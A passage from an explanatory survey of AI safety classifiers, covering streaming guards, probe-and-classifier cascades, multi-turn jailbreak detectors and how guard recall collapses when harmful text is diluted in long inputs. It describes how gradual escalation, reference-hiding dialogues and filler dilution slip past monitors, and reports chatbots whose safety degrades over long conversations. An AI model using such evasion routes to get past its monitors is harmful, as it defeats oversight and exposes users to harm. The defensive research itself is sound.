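A guard model that judges only finished replies reads each one once, but by then the user may have seen it. To intervene earlier, the guard has to keep checking as the reply grows. Zhao and colleagues simulated this by giving the ordinary version of Qwen3Guard the whole reply so far each time it grew by 32 tokens. For a reply of 1,024 tokens, the guard would make 32 checks and read

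$$32 + 64 + \dots + 1024 = 16{,}896$$

tokens, over 16 times the length of the reply, even before counting the prompt. Doubling the length of the reply roughly quadruples the total.

Caching avoids most of the repetition by storing the calculations for text the classifier has already processed, so each check only has to process the new tokens. Cunningham and colleagues used caching, but their exchange classifier still needed about 50% more computation than the old pair because a Haiku-sized model had to process every reply.

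Zhao and colleagues built a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that processes each token once and classifies it immediately. To train it, they needed to know where each harmful reply became harmful, but their labels covered only whole replies. They cut the replies off after each token and had several language models continue them. They marked a reply as harmful from the first token where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a larger model also classified the text up to that point as unsafe. The larger model's check matters because models can continue a harmless opening with something harmful.

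The streaming version's average F1 is about two points lower than the ordinary version's. In about 86% of 813 test replies, its first warning came in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first unsafe one. The streaming version has to judge ambiguous phrases before seeing the words that would clarify them, which Zhao and colleagues warn can cause missed harm and false alarms.

### Screening before a closer look

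Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so Cunningham and colleagues next tried a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. Because the user gets a refusal only if the second classifier agrees, the first can use a low threshold and raise many false alarms without annoying users.

The screen in this system cost about a third as much to run as the better classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the better classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

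$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43.$$

The screen accounts for 77% of that, because it reads everything. Further savings would have to come from a cheaper screen.

A cascade cannot catch anything its screen misses. If the screen sends 98% of harmful exchanges to the better classifier, which catches 95% of them, overall recall is 93%, and improving the better classifier cannot raise recall above 98%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the screen's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests.

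Their cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from a newer model and better engineering, since the new second classifier alone used a third as much compute. Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier. No attack from the bounty program got answers to all eight questions, but experts working outside it found universal attacks, using automated tools and much effort.

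### Probes inside the guarded model

The cheapest screen uses calculations that the chatbot has already made. As a language model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$z_t = w \cdot \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_t}}.$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations at token $t$, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The sum $z_t$, called a logit, can be any number, and the second formula converts it into a probability of harm.

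The chatbot's activations at each token reflect the prompt and the reply so far, because it uses both to choose its next word. A probe on these activations therefore works as an exchange classifier without processing the text again. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

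A probe that checks every token has many chances to be wrong, and one false alarm is enough to stop a reply. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging the logit over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

Suppose one odd word gets a logit of 8 and the 15 tokens before it each get −4. Without smoothing, the probe would give that word a 99.97% probability of harm. Averaging the 16 logits gives −3.25, or a probability of about 4%. A harmful passage keeps the logits high over many tokens, so smoothing delays the alarm but doesn't prevent it. Much longer windows made the probe worse. In use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number. Qwen3Guard's streaming version uses a simpler rule and raises an alarm only when two tokens in a row look harmful.

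Training the probe raised the same problem that Zhao and colleagues had with whole-reply labels. Two replies may begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one later turns dangerous. Ordinary training would pull the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token's error in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$, so tokens that the probe scores as harmless add very little to the training loss. The probe can then score the shared opening as harmless with little penalty, but it still incurs a large penalty for a confident alarm in a harmless conversation.

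On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The probe and the classifier made different mistakes, and averaging their logits worked better than using either alone. That advantage may be slightly exaggerated, because the researchers chose the weights for the average on the same exchanges they used to measure it.

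### The combined system

The final version uses a probe as the screen. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the Haiku 4.5 classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It used about one fortieth as much computation as the original exchange classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

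| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Cost (2025 design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The table shows a much smaller improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system also refuses about 12 more queries per 100,000 than the exchange classifier did, so users face slightly more refusals in exchange for part of its saving.

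Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%, far below Llama Guard 4's 11%. But the 11% comes from a test set covering 13 kinds of harm, while Anthropic's system looks for one narrow group of dangers in ordinary traffic, most of which is clearly harmless. People who ask about chemistry or biology for work probably get refusals much more often than once in 2,000 queries.

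The later tests strengthen the case for reading the prompt and reply together. Testers found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the three systems that do this. At the old rate, they would have found about 19. If the true rates were equal, a drop this large would occur less than 5% of the time. However, some of the improvement may come from other changes. The later systems also used newer classifiers, and for the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed how it paid testers.

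## Harm that builds up over several turns

Some harm takes more than one exchange to appear. Suppose a school's tutoring chatbot is allowed to explain ideas and give hints but not to do the homework. A student asks what a question means, then asks for a hint, then for a slightly more specific one. After a dozen such requests, the chatbot has supplied the whole solution, though no single reply contained more than a hint.

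Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, describe this slide from hints to solutions alongside more dangerous cases. A chatbot might reveal a person's employer, working hours and neighbourhood in separate replies. Each fact looks harmless, but together they could let a stranger find that person. In the notation used earlier, isolated scoring misses a harmful conversation $C$ when

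$$\max_t f(x_t) < \tau \quad \text{but} \quad F(C) \ge \theta,$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold for one message and $\theta$ is the threshold for the conversation. Mishra and colleagues define the gap for pairs of messages and replies, so an exchange classifier can have it too.

### Gradual escalation

In a multi-turn attack, a user tries to get harmful output from a chatbot through a series of messages in one conversation. In the best-known kind, gradual escalation, the user starts on a harmless topic and moves towards a forbidden one in small steps, building on the chatbot's answers. By the end, the harmful request looks like an ordinary follow-up question.

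Other attacks leave the subject of the last question in an earlier turn. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CoSafe*, had GPT-4 expand 1,400 harmful prompts into three-turn dialogues. The final question refers back to its subject with a phrase such as "a person with this condition", so a filter that reads only that question can't tell which condition the user means. The researchers compared how often five small open models gave harmful replies to the original prompts and to the dialogues:

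| Model | Harmful replies to single prompts | Harmful replies to dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 34.7% | 53.5% |
| Llama 2 | 14.5% | 39.4% |
| ChatGLM3 | 7.4% | 13.5% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3 | 34.9% | 11.0% |

Spreading a request over several turns doesn't make it more effective against every model. Three models became less safe, Mistral hardly changed, and Llama 3 became much safer. Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra context sometimes helped a model avoid an unsafe answer, and they observed that Llama 3 refused more questions. GPT-4 also changed or softened a few requests while rewriting them. The researchers found this in three of the 50 dialogues they checked.

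It is also unclear how harmless the individual messages of an attack look. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested this with a detector that pairs a user's text with the beginning of a compliant reply, such as "Sure". The detector calculates how training on that pair would change the model's weights, then compares that change with the one unsafe prompts typically produce. The researchers scored each user message separately and gave each conversation the highest score among its messages. The detector did no better than chance (AUC 0.50) at distinguishing 149 successful attacks by an automated escalation program from ordinary chats.

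The detector did better on 537 attacks written by people, with an AUC of 0.76 against ordinary chats. It worked best on them when it scored one message at a time. Many of these attacks probably contained at least one message that looked suspicious on its own. The automated attacks did not, at least by this detector's scores, so they fit the definition of the gap much better.

### More pressure or more attempts

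In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured how three open models responded to a user who kept pursuing one harmful request, about either specialised medical advice or weapons. A second copy of each model played the user, and Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

In short conversations, each side wrote two versions of every message, and the researchers followed every resulting branch up to the sixth reply. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. For long conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths per model and request and followed them to the 51st reply. The table shows the share of replies that were safe at each point:

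| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The obvious explanation is that a long conversation wears down a model's resistance. A rival explanation is that each message is simply another attempt. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

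$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 10\%$, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time, even if the model is no weaker at the end than at the start. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) cites supporting evidence from Yang and colleagues, who found that multi-turn attacks were roughly equivalent to retrying single-turn ones. The success rate after $k$ attempts followed the curve $S(k) = A - Be^{-ck}$, which rises quickly at first and then levels off at $A$. The formula for independent attempts is a special case, with $A = B = 1$ and $c = -\ln(1-p)$.

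Published success rates often can't separate the two explanations. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that attack methods differ in how many turns they allow, when they retry and how they judge success. A method with a higher success rate may just have a larger search budget.

*MultiBreak* (2026) offers some evidence against the more-attempts explanation. It compared multi-turn conversations with single-turn prompts on the same harmful goals, with one attempt each, and the conversations succeeded more often. But a separate attack program wrote the single-turn prompts, so the conversations may have succeeded more often because they were better written. A six-turn conversation also counted as one attempt, although it gave the attacker six messages.

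Salmani and Lewis's results are more informative because they show the share of safe replies at each position in the conversation. That share fell, whereas it would have stayed flat if every message were an independent attempt with the same chance of success. The fall could still be consistent with a constant risk per message if a model that has complied once keeps complying because its earlier answer remains in the conversation.

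Even this mixture can't explain the whole decline. In four of the six rows, the share of safe first replies rounded to 100%, so at most 0.5% were unsafe. If every later message carried the same risk, and no conversation recovered after its first unsafe reply, at least $0.995^{51} = 77\%$ of the last replies would be safe. The observed figures for those four rows were between 22% and 44%, so later messages must have been more dangerous than the first.

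The simulated user may have become better at eliciting unsafe replies. The first message was fixed, but a model wrote the later ones after seeing the assistant's replies. To test this, Salmani and Lewis also ran Llama Guard on the user's messages and found that they generally became safer while the assistant's replies became less safe. This rules out increasingly blatant requests as the main cause. But a message can elicit an unsafe reply even if a classifier rates it as safe, and gradual escalation relies on such messages.

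The size of the decline also depends on Llama Guard 4, which wrongly flagged 11% of safe English replies in one of Meta's tests. Salmani and Lewis warn that hostile messages may influence a judge that reads the whole conversation. They used only two requests, so their study shows that safety can collapse in long conversations but not how often it does.

The two explanations call for different filters. If attackers mostly retry, a filter can just count refusals and look for repeated requests, but if they escalate gradually, it has to interpret the messages together. A general-purpose filter needs to do both.

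### Users in distress

Harm can also build up when nobody is attacking the chatbot. Salmani and Lewis cite a lawsuit over a teenager who died by suicide after a months-long attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, and the death of a man who had talked to a chatbot called Eliza for six weeks. They note that these accounts do not establish that the chatbots caused the deaths.

A person in distress may write that they slept badly, then that they have stopped seeing friends, then that nothing is likely to improve. Many people send one message like this after a bad day. A low threshold for single messages would flag all these people, while a high one could miss someone who has written such messages every night for a month. The chatbot's replies matter too, because a chatbot that responds carefully at first may later start agreeing with the user that things are hopeless.

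OpenAI acknowledged in an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the model might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks its rules.

The same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued the company. Their complaint in Raine v. OpenAI alleges that OpenAI's own moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with confidence above 50% and 23 with confidence above 90%. It also alleges that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and says that ChatGPT directed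 him to seek help more than 100 times.

If these counts are right, isolated scoring detected the danger in this case, since many single messages would have crossed an ordinary threshold. According to the family, there was no response to the flags as they accumulated. Even a simple weekly count would have shown a sevenfold rise, though it would have to continue from one chat to the next because the messages came over several months.

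OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT handles these conversations. In September 2025 it began sending some sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models, and it introduced parental controls that can alert parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. In October it reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen for their difficulty. That figure comes from OpenAI's own test of the model's replies, so it doesn't show how well a monitor would recognise a user whose condition is getting worse. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages, partly from how they use their accounts over time, so that it could apply stricter rules to teenagers.

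A distressed user also needs a different response from an attacker. Blocking an attacker's conversation prevents harm, but cutting off a distressed person could add to it, so a monitor for distress would do better to change how the chatbot answers or bring in a person who can help.

### Combining the scores of separate messages

Combining the existing classifier's scores for each message is the least resource-intensive way to judge a conversation. If six messages score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5, none crosses it, but the steady rise is suspicious. A good rule for combining the scores should flag this conversation but not a harmless one with 30 messages that each score 0.05.

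| Rule | Rising chat | Harmless chat | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Mean score | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| $1-\prod(1-s_i)$ | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| Running sum above a baseline of 0.15 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Peak plus accumulation | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.7 |

Using the highest message score gives the same decisions as scoring each message in isolation. The mean is worse, because it can never exceed the highest score. Giving later messages more weight doesn't help much. With weights that rise evenly from 1 to 2, the rising chat scores 0.33. Corll proves that if every message has the same score $s$, any weighted average equals $s$, however long the conversation is.

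The third rule treats each score as the probability that the message is harmful and calculates the probability that at least one is:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-s_i).$$

The rule flags the rising chat at the fourth message, but it also flags the harmless chat at the 14th because small scores add up. It assumes that the scores are independent, but one harmless feature of a conversation, such as a medical topic, can raise every score in it. The rule then counts the same weak evidence 30 times. It also measures the wrong thing for the tutoring chatbot, where the harm came from the messages combined and no single message was harmful.

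A running sum avoids some of this by counting only scores above a normal level. Corll mentions a standard version called CUSUM, which engineers use to detect when a process has changed. With a baseline $k$, the total after message $t$ is

$$c_t = \max(0,\; c_{t-1} + s_t - k).$$

With $k = 0.15$, the total for the rising chat is 0.40 after four messages and 0.65 after five, so the fifth triggers the alarm. The harmless chat stays at zero however long it lasts. The baseline is hard to choose because a legitimate conversation about poisons might score 0.20 on every message and trigger an alarm at the 10th, while an attacker who kept every message below 0.15 would never trigger one.

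Corll's own rule, peak plus accumulation, starts with the highest score and adds to it:

$$\text{score} = \max_i s_i + 0.45\,m + 0.15\,(d-1) + \text{bonuses}.$$

Here $m$ is the share of messages with a score above zero, and $d$ is the number of different kinds of suspicious phrase in the conversation. The system adds 0.2 if the scores rise steadily near the end, and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. It caps the total at 1 and blocks the conversation at 0.7. The rising chat gets $0.45 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 1.10$, capped at 1.00, and the harmless one gets $0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50$.

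That result is fragile, because an ordinary classifier gives almost every message a score above zero. With such a classifier, the share $m$ would always be close to 1, and one message with a score of 0.25 would be enough to block a harmless chat. Corll's system avoids this by giving points only for phrases on a fixed list, so most ordinary messages score exactly zero. The system is also very fast because it needs no language model.

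On 10,654 conversations, the rule had a recall of 90.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.20%. Most of the harmless conversations were real, but Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from sentences in the same categories that the phrase list covers. Recall also depended on the weight on $m$. When Corll raised it from 0.375 to 0.400, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a group of attacks that scored 0.3 on every message now reached exactly 0.7.

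The rule caught no attacks in two other collections, one of which consisted of gradual escalation. Those attackers used ordinary language, so their messages scored zero on the phrase list and the rule had nothing to add up. Every rule in the table has the same limit, because it can combine weak signals, but if harm appears only in the relation between messages, their separate scores may contain no signal.

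### Detectors that learn from the sequence

A learned detector can keep more than one number per message. *DeepContext*, which Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) developed at the company Highflame, turns each new message into a list of numbers called an embedding, which represents its meaning. A recurrent network then uses the embedding to update its memory of the conversation:

$$h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t.$$

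The old memory is $h_{t-1}$, and $\tilde h_t$ is a proposed new memory based on it and the latest message. The values in $z_t$, between 0 and 1, determine how much of each part of the memory to replace, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. If the network has learned that an early question is relevant, it can keep that part of the memory almost unchanged through ten turns of small talk. The final classifier uses the memory and the latest embedding, so an openly harmful message can still be flagged immediately.

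The memory stays the same size, so the computation needed for each turn doesn't grow with the conversation. DeepContext takes about 19 milliseconds per turn on a graphics card. On 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations, it reached an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best existing detectors and 0.51 for both Llama Guard 4 and the largest Qwen3Guard. But it had an advantage, because its training data included other examples from some of the collections used in the test.

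A recurrent network has to keep or discard information from each turn before later turns show whether it matters. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) instead uses attention, which lets a network go back to earlier turns and give more weight to the ones that matter most. In this detector, built at the security company Zscaler, a language model first reads each turn separately and summarises it as an embedding. A smaller network then compares the embeddings, and it can also use individual words from any turn.

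Processing the turns separately greatly reduces computation. Full attention compares every token with every other, so 24 turns of 256 tokens would require $6{,}144^2$, or about 38 million, comparisons in each layer. Processing each turn separately requires $24 \times 256^2$, or about 1.6 million. The second level adds relatively little because it processes only 24 turn summaries and one entry for the whole conversation.

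On a test of 14,038 conversations, this detector had an F1 of 0.94, a recall of 92.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training for the task, had an F1 of 0.87, a recall of 78.3% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. When Hu and colleagues replaced the detector's second level with a plain average of the turn summaries, recall fell to 75.6% and the false-positive rate rose to 4.6%. Both versions used the same kind of encoder and the same test, so this is good evidence that comparing turns helps. Averaging embeddings has much the same weakness as averaging scores, because the other turns outweigh the few important ones.

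Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, take a different approach and write the suspicious sequences down as rules. Their system first checks each turn for 15 facts, such as whether the user has stated a harmful goal or the assistant has given detailed instructions. It then applies ten rules. A rule of the form

$$\mathbf{F}(p \wedge \mathbf{X}q)$$

means that at some point $p$ is true and $q$ is true in the next turn. For example, $p$ could be that the user states a harmful goal, and $q$ that the assistant gives substantial help. An alarm comes with the rule and the turns that triggered it, so a moderator can check the decision. Six of the ten rules link adjacent turns, and the system can also carry forward facts such as a goal that is still active.

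Every SpecGuard rule requires the assistant to have given substantial help, so a user's growing despair could not trigger an alert by itself. The learned detectors may also miss it, because their developers trained them mainly to recognise attempts to manipulate a chatbot, and a distressed user usually isn't making one. High scores on multi-turn attacks are therefore little evidence that a detector would notice someone at risk.

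### When length gives away the answer

If the harmful conversations in a test are longer or shorter than the harmless ones, a detector can score well just by measuring length. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) show how large this effect can be in *PsychoPass*. They ran 7,525 gradual-escalation attacks on four language models and represented each conversation as a path through its message embeddings. They trained classifiers to tell successful attacks from failed ones by the shape of the path.

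The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.991. But successful attacks ended as soon as they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks continued to the limit of eight turns. Removing the number of turns from the classifiers' input made almost no difference, because the total length of the path provided nearly the same information. When Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut them all to six, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

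They estimate how much of the original result came from length by converting each AUC into a distance $d$ between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.991 corresponds to $d = 3.35$, and one of 0.70 to $d = 0.74$. If length and shape are independent, their squared distances add up, so shape accounts for $0.74^2/3.35^2$, or about 5%, and length for the other 95%. This is only a rough estimate, because the shorter test used a different mix of conversations. About 640 of more than 5,000 successful attacks lasted long enough to be included.

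With only the first two turns of these conversations, the AUC for predicting the outcome was still 0.61. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.57 on all six turns and fell to chance when given only four. A path's shape weakly predicted whether an attack would succeed, but every conversation in the study was an attack, so the results don't show that shape distinguishes attacks from harmless chats.

Differences in conversation length may also have raised other detectors' scores. In the DeepContext test, attacks had a median of seven turns and harmless conversations a median of four. Length could not have identified every attack, but it could have helped, and the comparison included no length-only baseline to measure how much. The bias is reversed in *PsychoPass*, where successful attacks were the short conversations. A detector that learned to use length on one of these datasets would make systematic mistakes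 on the other.

Hu and colleagues partly guarded against this by including deliberately long harmless conversations. They also report that their detector puts more attention on late turns in attacks than in harmless chats, 2.7 times as much at the 14th turn, and interpret this as a sign that it detects escalation. But the same pattern would appear if harmless chats were less likely than attacks to have a 14th turn.

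An extreme case is a collection of 1,800 conversations based on the work of Yu and colleagues. Mishra and colleagues found that every gradual attack in it had three user turns and every other conversation had one. Counting user turns therefore gave a perfect AUC of 1.0, while GPT-4o mini, which read the transcripts, scored 0.66.

### A comparison at equal length

Mishra and colleagues tried to remove this advantage when they tested their own detector, CRA-Net. At each turn, it measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic, how much the chatbot has revealed about particular people or organisations, and whether refusals are becoming rarer. A small recurrent network combines these signals with a few others, such as the length of the reply. The researchers trained it on artificial conversations with eight user turns each, including harmless ones on similar topics for every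 type of attack.

They then tested it on 750 attacks and 222 ordinary chats from another source, all with exactly three user turns. They describe the attacks as written by people. The main results were:

| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, smallest version | 0.997 |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B version | 0.695 |
| Weighted sum of CRA-Net's three signals | 0.063 |

The ranking suggests that a good guard model reading a short conversation can outperform a special-purpose detector that summarises it. Llama Guard 3 had scored 0.996 on the artificial conversations, so a high score on those did not guarantee success here.

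These numbers warrant caution. The attacks come from a collection by Yu and colleagues, who report that GPT-4 wrote the dialogues from single prompts, so this is not a test on human-written conversations in the usual sense. The ordinary chats also differ from the attacks in style as well as in harmfulness. The weighted sum shows how much such differences can matter. Its AUC of 0.063 means that it ranked the ordinary chats above the attacks almost every time. Reversing its ranking would give an AUC of 0.937, which is better than CRA-Net's, but it makes no sense for a detector to treat less drift and fewer disclosures as more dangerous.

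CRA-Net also lacked a usable threshold, despite its high AUC. At the threshold Mishra and colleagues chose using artificial conversations, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the ordinary chats. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 90% of the attacks would have flagged 16.2% of the ordinary chats. CRA-Net also performed poorly on types of attack it wasn't trained on. When the researchers trained it on four of their five types of artificial attack and tested it on the fifth, the average AUC was 0.63, and for two of the types it was below chance.

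Qwen3Guard's near-perfect score may not carry over to other attacks either. Its largest version caught only 36% of the attacks in the DeepContext test, although that figure depends on a threshold, unlike the near-perfect score, which is an AUC. The attacks in the DeepContext test were also longer and came from six collections, some of which include attacks by human testers.

The main argument for CRA-Net is its speed, but the advantage is smaller when the time needed to calculate its signals is included. The network itself needs only 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation. Calculating the signals took 73 milliseconds per turn, while Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds to read the entire transcript.

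Sheta and colleagues ran a stricter test of their own detector, using human-written attacks and 2,000 real chats chosen to have a similar mix of lengths. The detector's AUC was 0.76 against the real chats, down from 0.98 against 183 artificial harmless chats, most of them only two turns long. The artificial chats were shorter and more polished, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from length. A threshold that had worked on the artificial chats flagged more than 90% of the real ones.

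## What goes wrong when a filter reads a long transcript

A guard model can take a whole conversation as input and still miss the harmful part. A long transcript also gives a filter more chances to flag something harmless, and takes more compute to process.

In their test of DeepContext, Albrethsen and colleagues gave four language models either the whole transcript or only the last five turns. With only five turns, Llama Guard 4's F1 score rose from 0.42 to 0.51, and GPT-5 nano's rose from 0.58 to 0.65. The other two did about equally well either way, so none of the four gained from the extra turns. But a filter that always reads only the last five turns can miss an attack spread over more turns than that.

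### Harmful text in a growing input

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how much guard models miss as the input grows. They surrounded harmful and harmless prompts and replies from 17 safety benchmarks with filler, making texts of 256 to 32,768 words. They took the filler from English Wikipedia and removed passages that guard models had flagged. Since the filler adds no harm, a reliable guard should classify each prompt or reply the same way at every length.

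They tested 13 guard models, two of them in both a strict and a lenient mode, for a total of 15 sets of results. The table shows recall for five of these, with the false-positive rate on the longest inputs in the last column:

| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Harmless texts flagged at 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 14% | 0.1% | 43% |
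| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 33% | 5% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 89% | 87% | 50% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% | 20% |

Across all 15 guards, recall fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of harmless texts labelled safe fell by only 1.3 points. Most guards therefore became more likely to label a text safe. WildGuard's result is partly a formatting failure. Nearly 40% of its outputs at the longest length were not readable verdicts, and Chen and colleagues counted each one as a mistake. That is why it seems to flag 43% of harmless texts while catching almost no harmful ones.

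OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a policy the operator writes, performed best, although it flagged about a fifth of the harmless texts at every length. Llama Guard 4 lost more than half its recall by 1,024 words, a length an ordinary chat can easily reach.

### Dilution or length

Filler makes the text longer and also dilutes it, meaning that the harmful part becomes a smaller share of the whole. To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen and colleagues made a second set of texts by repeating each harmful passage until it filled the required length, which kept the harmful share at 100%.

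Average recall fell from 85% to 67.5% on the repeated passages and from 76% to 25% on the texts with filler. By this comparison, length accounts for about a third of the loss on the texts with filler, and dilution accounts for the rest. The repeated passages may understate the effect of length, because a guard that misses one copy can still detect another.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, found dilution in a different task. They gave three small language models numbered lists of sentences and asked which were toxic, offensive or hateful. Adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed caused the models to find fewer of the harmful ones. The models still estimated the proportion of harmful sentences fairly well, but often picked the wrong sentences. A model like this might correctly flag a thread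 as abusive but point a moderator to a harmless comment.

### Why dilution weakens the verdict

Before it gives a verdict, a guard model distributes its attention over all the tokens in its input, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose the harmful passage has 100 tokens and each receives 20 times as much weight as a filler token. With $m$ filler tokens, the passage's share of the attention is

$$\frac{100 \times 20}{100 \times 20 + m}.$$

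The share falls from 93% with 150 filler tokens to 6% with 32,000, even though the model prefers the harmful tokens just as strongly.

Chen and colleagues measured this share in six guard models. It fell by a factor of three to five between the shortest and longest inputs, while the text grew 128-fold. They also measured the margin between the model's scores for its two possible answers:

$$\text{margin} = \ell(\text{unsafe}) - \ell(\text{safe}).$$

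The guard outputs "unsafe" when the margin is positive. Margins shrank as attention to the harmful passage fell, and recall fell as margins shrank. Both relationships remained after the researchers controlled for length, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.83.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed which text the guard models could attend to. On inputs of 8,192 words or more, hiding the filler raised recall from 48% to 70%. When the researchers instead hid the harmful passage and left the same amount of filler visible, the guards still flagged 24% of the inputs. Those flags were presumably false alarms on harmful inputs, so the 48% probably overstates how often the guards detected the harmful passage.

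Each layer of a guard model has many attention heads, which distribute attention separately. In total, 5% of the heads supplied between 28% and 52% of all the attention to the harmful passage. Increasing the attention that a selected 5% of heads gave to the passage eightfold raised recall by 6.4 points, but hiding the filler helped far more. The same eightfold increase in random heads had almost no effect.

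### Two remedies and their costs

Chen and colleagues tested two remedies that need no retraining. One sharpens attention in the selected heads by dividing their scores by a number below 1 before converting the scores into weights. In the example above, dividing by 0.5 would raise the 20-fold preference to 400-fold and the harmful passage's share among 32,000 filler tokens from 6% to 56%. An operator needs access to the model's internal calculations to do this.

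The other remedy cuts the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard on each, and flags the whole text if any chunk is unsafe. This works with any guard. For both remedies, the researchers chose the settings according to the length of the text and whether it was a prompt or a reply. The table gives averages for six guard models:

| Method | F1 | Harmless texts flagged | Tokens processed at 32,768 words |
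|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64.9% | 16.9% | 1 times the original |
| Sharpened attention | 76.4% | 21.9% | 1.76 times |
| Chunks | 82.0% | 29.4% | 2.94 times |

On the longest inputs, chunking raised F1 from 40% to 79%. It helped little with guards that already performed well. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3Guard gained 1.8 points and PolyGuard gained nothing.

Chunking also brings back much of the weakness of isolated scoring. If a tutoring chatbot gives away an answer one hint at a time, each chunk may contain only a hint. The *LongGuard* tests can't measure this weakness because their harmful content is confined to one passage that is harmful on its own.

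### What encyclopedia filler means for real chats

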